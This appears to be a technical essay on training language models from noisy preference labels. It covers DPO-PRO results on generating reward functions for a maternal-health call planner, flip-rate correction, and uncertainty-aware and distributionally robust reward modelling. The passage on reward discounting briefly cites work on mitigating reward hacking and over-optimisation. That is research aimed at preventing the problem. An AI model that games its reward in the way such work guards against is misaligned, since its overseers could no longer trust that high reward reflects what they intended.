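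To collect preferences, the researchers wrote 190 instructions and generated 20 candidate reward functions for each. They ran the planner on every candidate and formed 50 pairs per instruction, or 9,500 in total. For each pair, they showed GPT-4o-mini how each function distributed benefits across groups of mothers and had it choose the better function, repeating this ten times. They used these choices to estimate the preference probability that DPO-PRO needs.

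They then fine-tuned Phi-3-mini on these preferences, with and without a simulated flip rate of 0.3. The table gives the reward under human-designed functions and the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini preferred the resulting call plan to the plan from the dataset's preferred function. The number after each arrow is the result with added noise.

| Method | Human-designed reward | Win rate |
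|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5,465 → 5,707 | 15.4 → 13.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 5,480 → 5,675 | 15.9 → 12.1 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 5,678 → 5,808 | 17.7 → 14.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.3 | 5,797 → 5,905 | 15.7 → 17.8 |

DPO-PRO earned 2% to 6% more reward than DPO at these radii. Gemini 2.0 did better than both, with a reward of 6,073 and a win rate of 24.8%. It was not fine-tuned, but it revised its formulas after repeated simulations. Gemini's running time grows with the number of mothers, while the fine-tuned model's does not.

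Added noise raised the human-designed reward for every fine-tuned method. Kim and colleagues suggest that the noise prevented overfitting to labels that were already unreliable. Flipping some labels also moves every preference probability towards one half, so the judge's preferences have less influence on the policy. The largest radius has a similar effect and gave the best reward in both settings, which suggests that the judge's votes were overconfident.

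An earlier version of the experiment, in which Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with ρ = 0.1, gives reason for doubt. DPO's win rate fell from 55.0% without added noise to 45.0% with it, while DPO-PRO's rose from 35.3% to 63.9%. Corrupting the labels is unlikely to have improved DPO-PRO's answers that much, so the results probably vary greatly between runs. The appendix also gives the Dr. DPO loss as β′ log E[exp(ℓ/β′)], which is the pessimistic form. If the code follows that formula, the rows labelled Dr. DPO don't test optimistic weighting, either here or in the same researchers' UltraFeedback experiment.

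This design accounts for uncertainty only in the preference probability. The planner takes the reward function and the estimated transition probabilities as given. For an instruction to prefer young and elderly mothers, the DPO model wrote a function that also gave points for low education and low income. The DPO-PRO model dropped the points for low income but kept those for low education, so the planner would still favour less educated mothers, although the instruction didn't mention education.

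The ten votes on each pair also come from one judge, GPT-4o-mini, so they measure how often it changes its answer, not whether health workers would agree with it. If it makes the same mistake ten times, the preference probability is 0 or 1, which DPO-PRO's adversary can't change.

Accounting for uncertainty about the reward itself would require a different planner. When instructed to prioritise midday calls, the DPO model gave 3 points to mothers who had asked for calls between 10:30 and 12:30, and 2 points to those who had asked for the next slot. The DPO-PRO model gave points only for the later slot. A planner could keep both interpretations and choose a call plan that does reasonably well under each, though Kim and colleagues didn't test this. BROIL takes this approach with a posterior over reward functions.

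### Correcting labels and then training cautiously

A developer with a separate reward model can correct for wrong labels and then train the policy cautiously, but the correction changes how much caution is needed. Suppose 80 of 100 labellers choose A and the flip rate estimated from an audit is 10%. The correction raises the estimated share who prefer A from 0.80 to 0.875, and the reward gap from 1.39 to 1.95. The standard error of the gap rises proportionally more, from 0.25 to 0.46, because the correction also magnifies sampling error. Uncertainty about the flip rate adds further uncertainty to the gap. A developer who used the uncertainty from before the correction would train the policy with too little caution.

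Caution also requires a reward model that captures annotator disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar reward gaps for pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they largely agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of a single combined label. A single score from such a model gives the policy no information about whether an answer is contested.

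Some methods make the policy more cautious when labels conflict, without correcting the conflict. The *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) outputs a distribution of rewards. When its developers reversed some training labels, its uncertainty reflected the added noise, and it was also less certain about unfamiliar inputs. According to Hahami and colleagues, the method then penalises the policy for this uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly discounts an action when the value estimates in an ensemble differ or when human ratings vary. It assumes that uncertainty limits the size of any reward error, which rules out errors that everyone shares.

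A flip-rate correction responds to an 80% vote for A by making the reward model more confident in A, while these methods respond in the opposite way. Using both could count the same errors twice. With 10,000 votes instead of 100, the standard error of the corrected gap falls from 0.46 to about 0.05, but the votes are still split 80 to 20. A penalty on the standard error would nearly disappear, as it should if the flip rate is known, but a penalty on the spread of the votes would stay the same.

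Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, make both reward fitting and policy optimisation robust, but they target changes in the prompts. During reward fitting, their adversary gives more weight to comparisons with high losses. During policy optimisation, it gives more weight to prompts on which the policy scores poorly, and they treat the learned scores as correct. When they trained on one collection of preferences and tested on others, accuracy improved on average, most clearly on reasoning.

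Their reward-fitting stage could make label noise worse. It uses total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves but not how far. With a radius of 0.1 and a batch of 64 comparisons, the adversary can raise the weight of the comparison with the highest loss from 1.6% to 11.6%. If that comparison has a wrong label, the error counts about seven times as much.

Other work starts from corrupted data. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2024) assume that an attacker alters a fixed fraction of the comparisons, and prove guarantees for finding a near-optimal policy from the resulting data. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) is closest in aim to a combined pipeline because it addresses corrupted labels and over-optimisation together.

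In their ensemble experiments, Coste and colleagues compared ordinary with cautious policy training after reversing 25% of the labels, which is half of a direct test. The other half would repeat both kinds of training with reward models corrected for the known flip rate. A further version could replace the reversed labels with a real minority that splits the votes in the same way, to measure how much the correction harms that minority.
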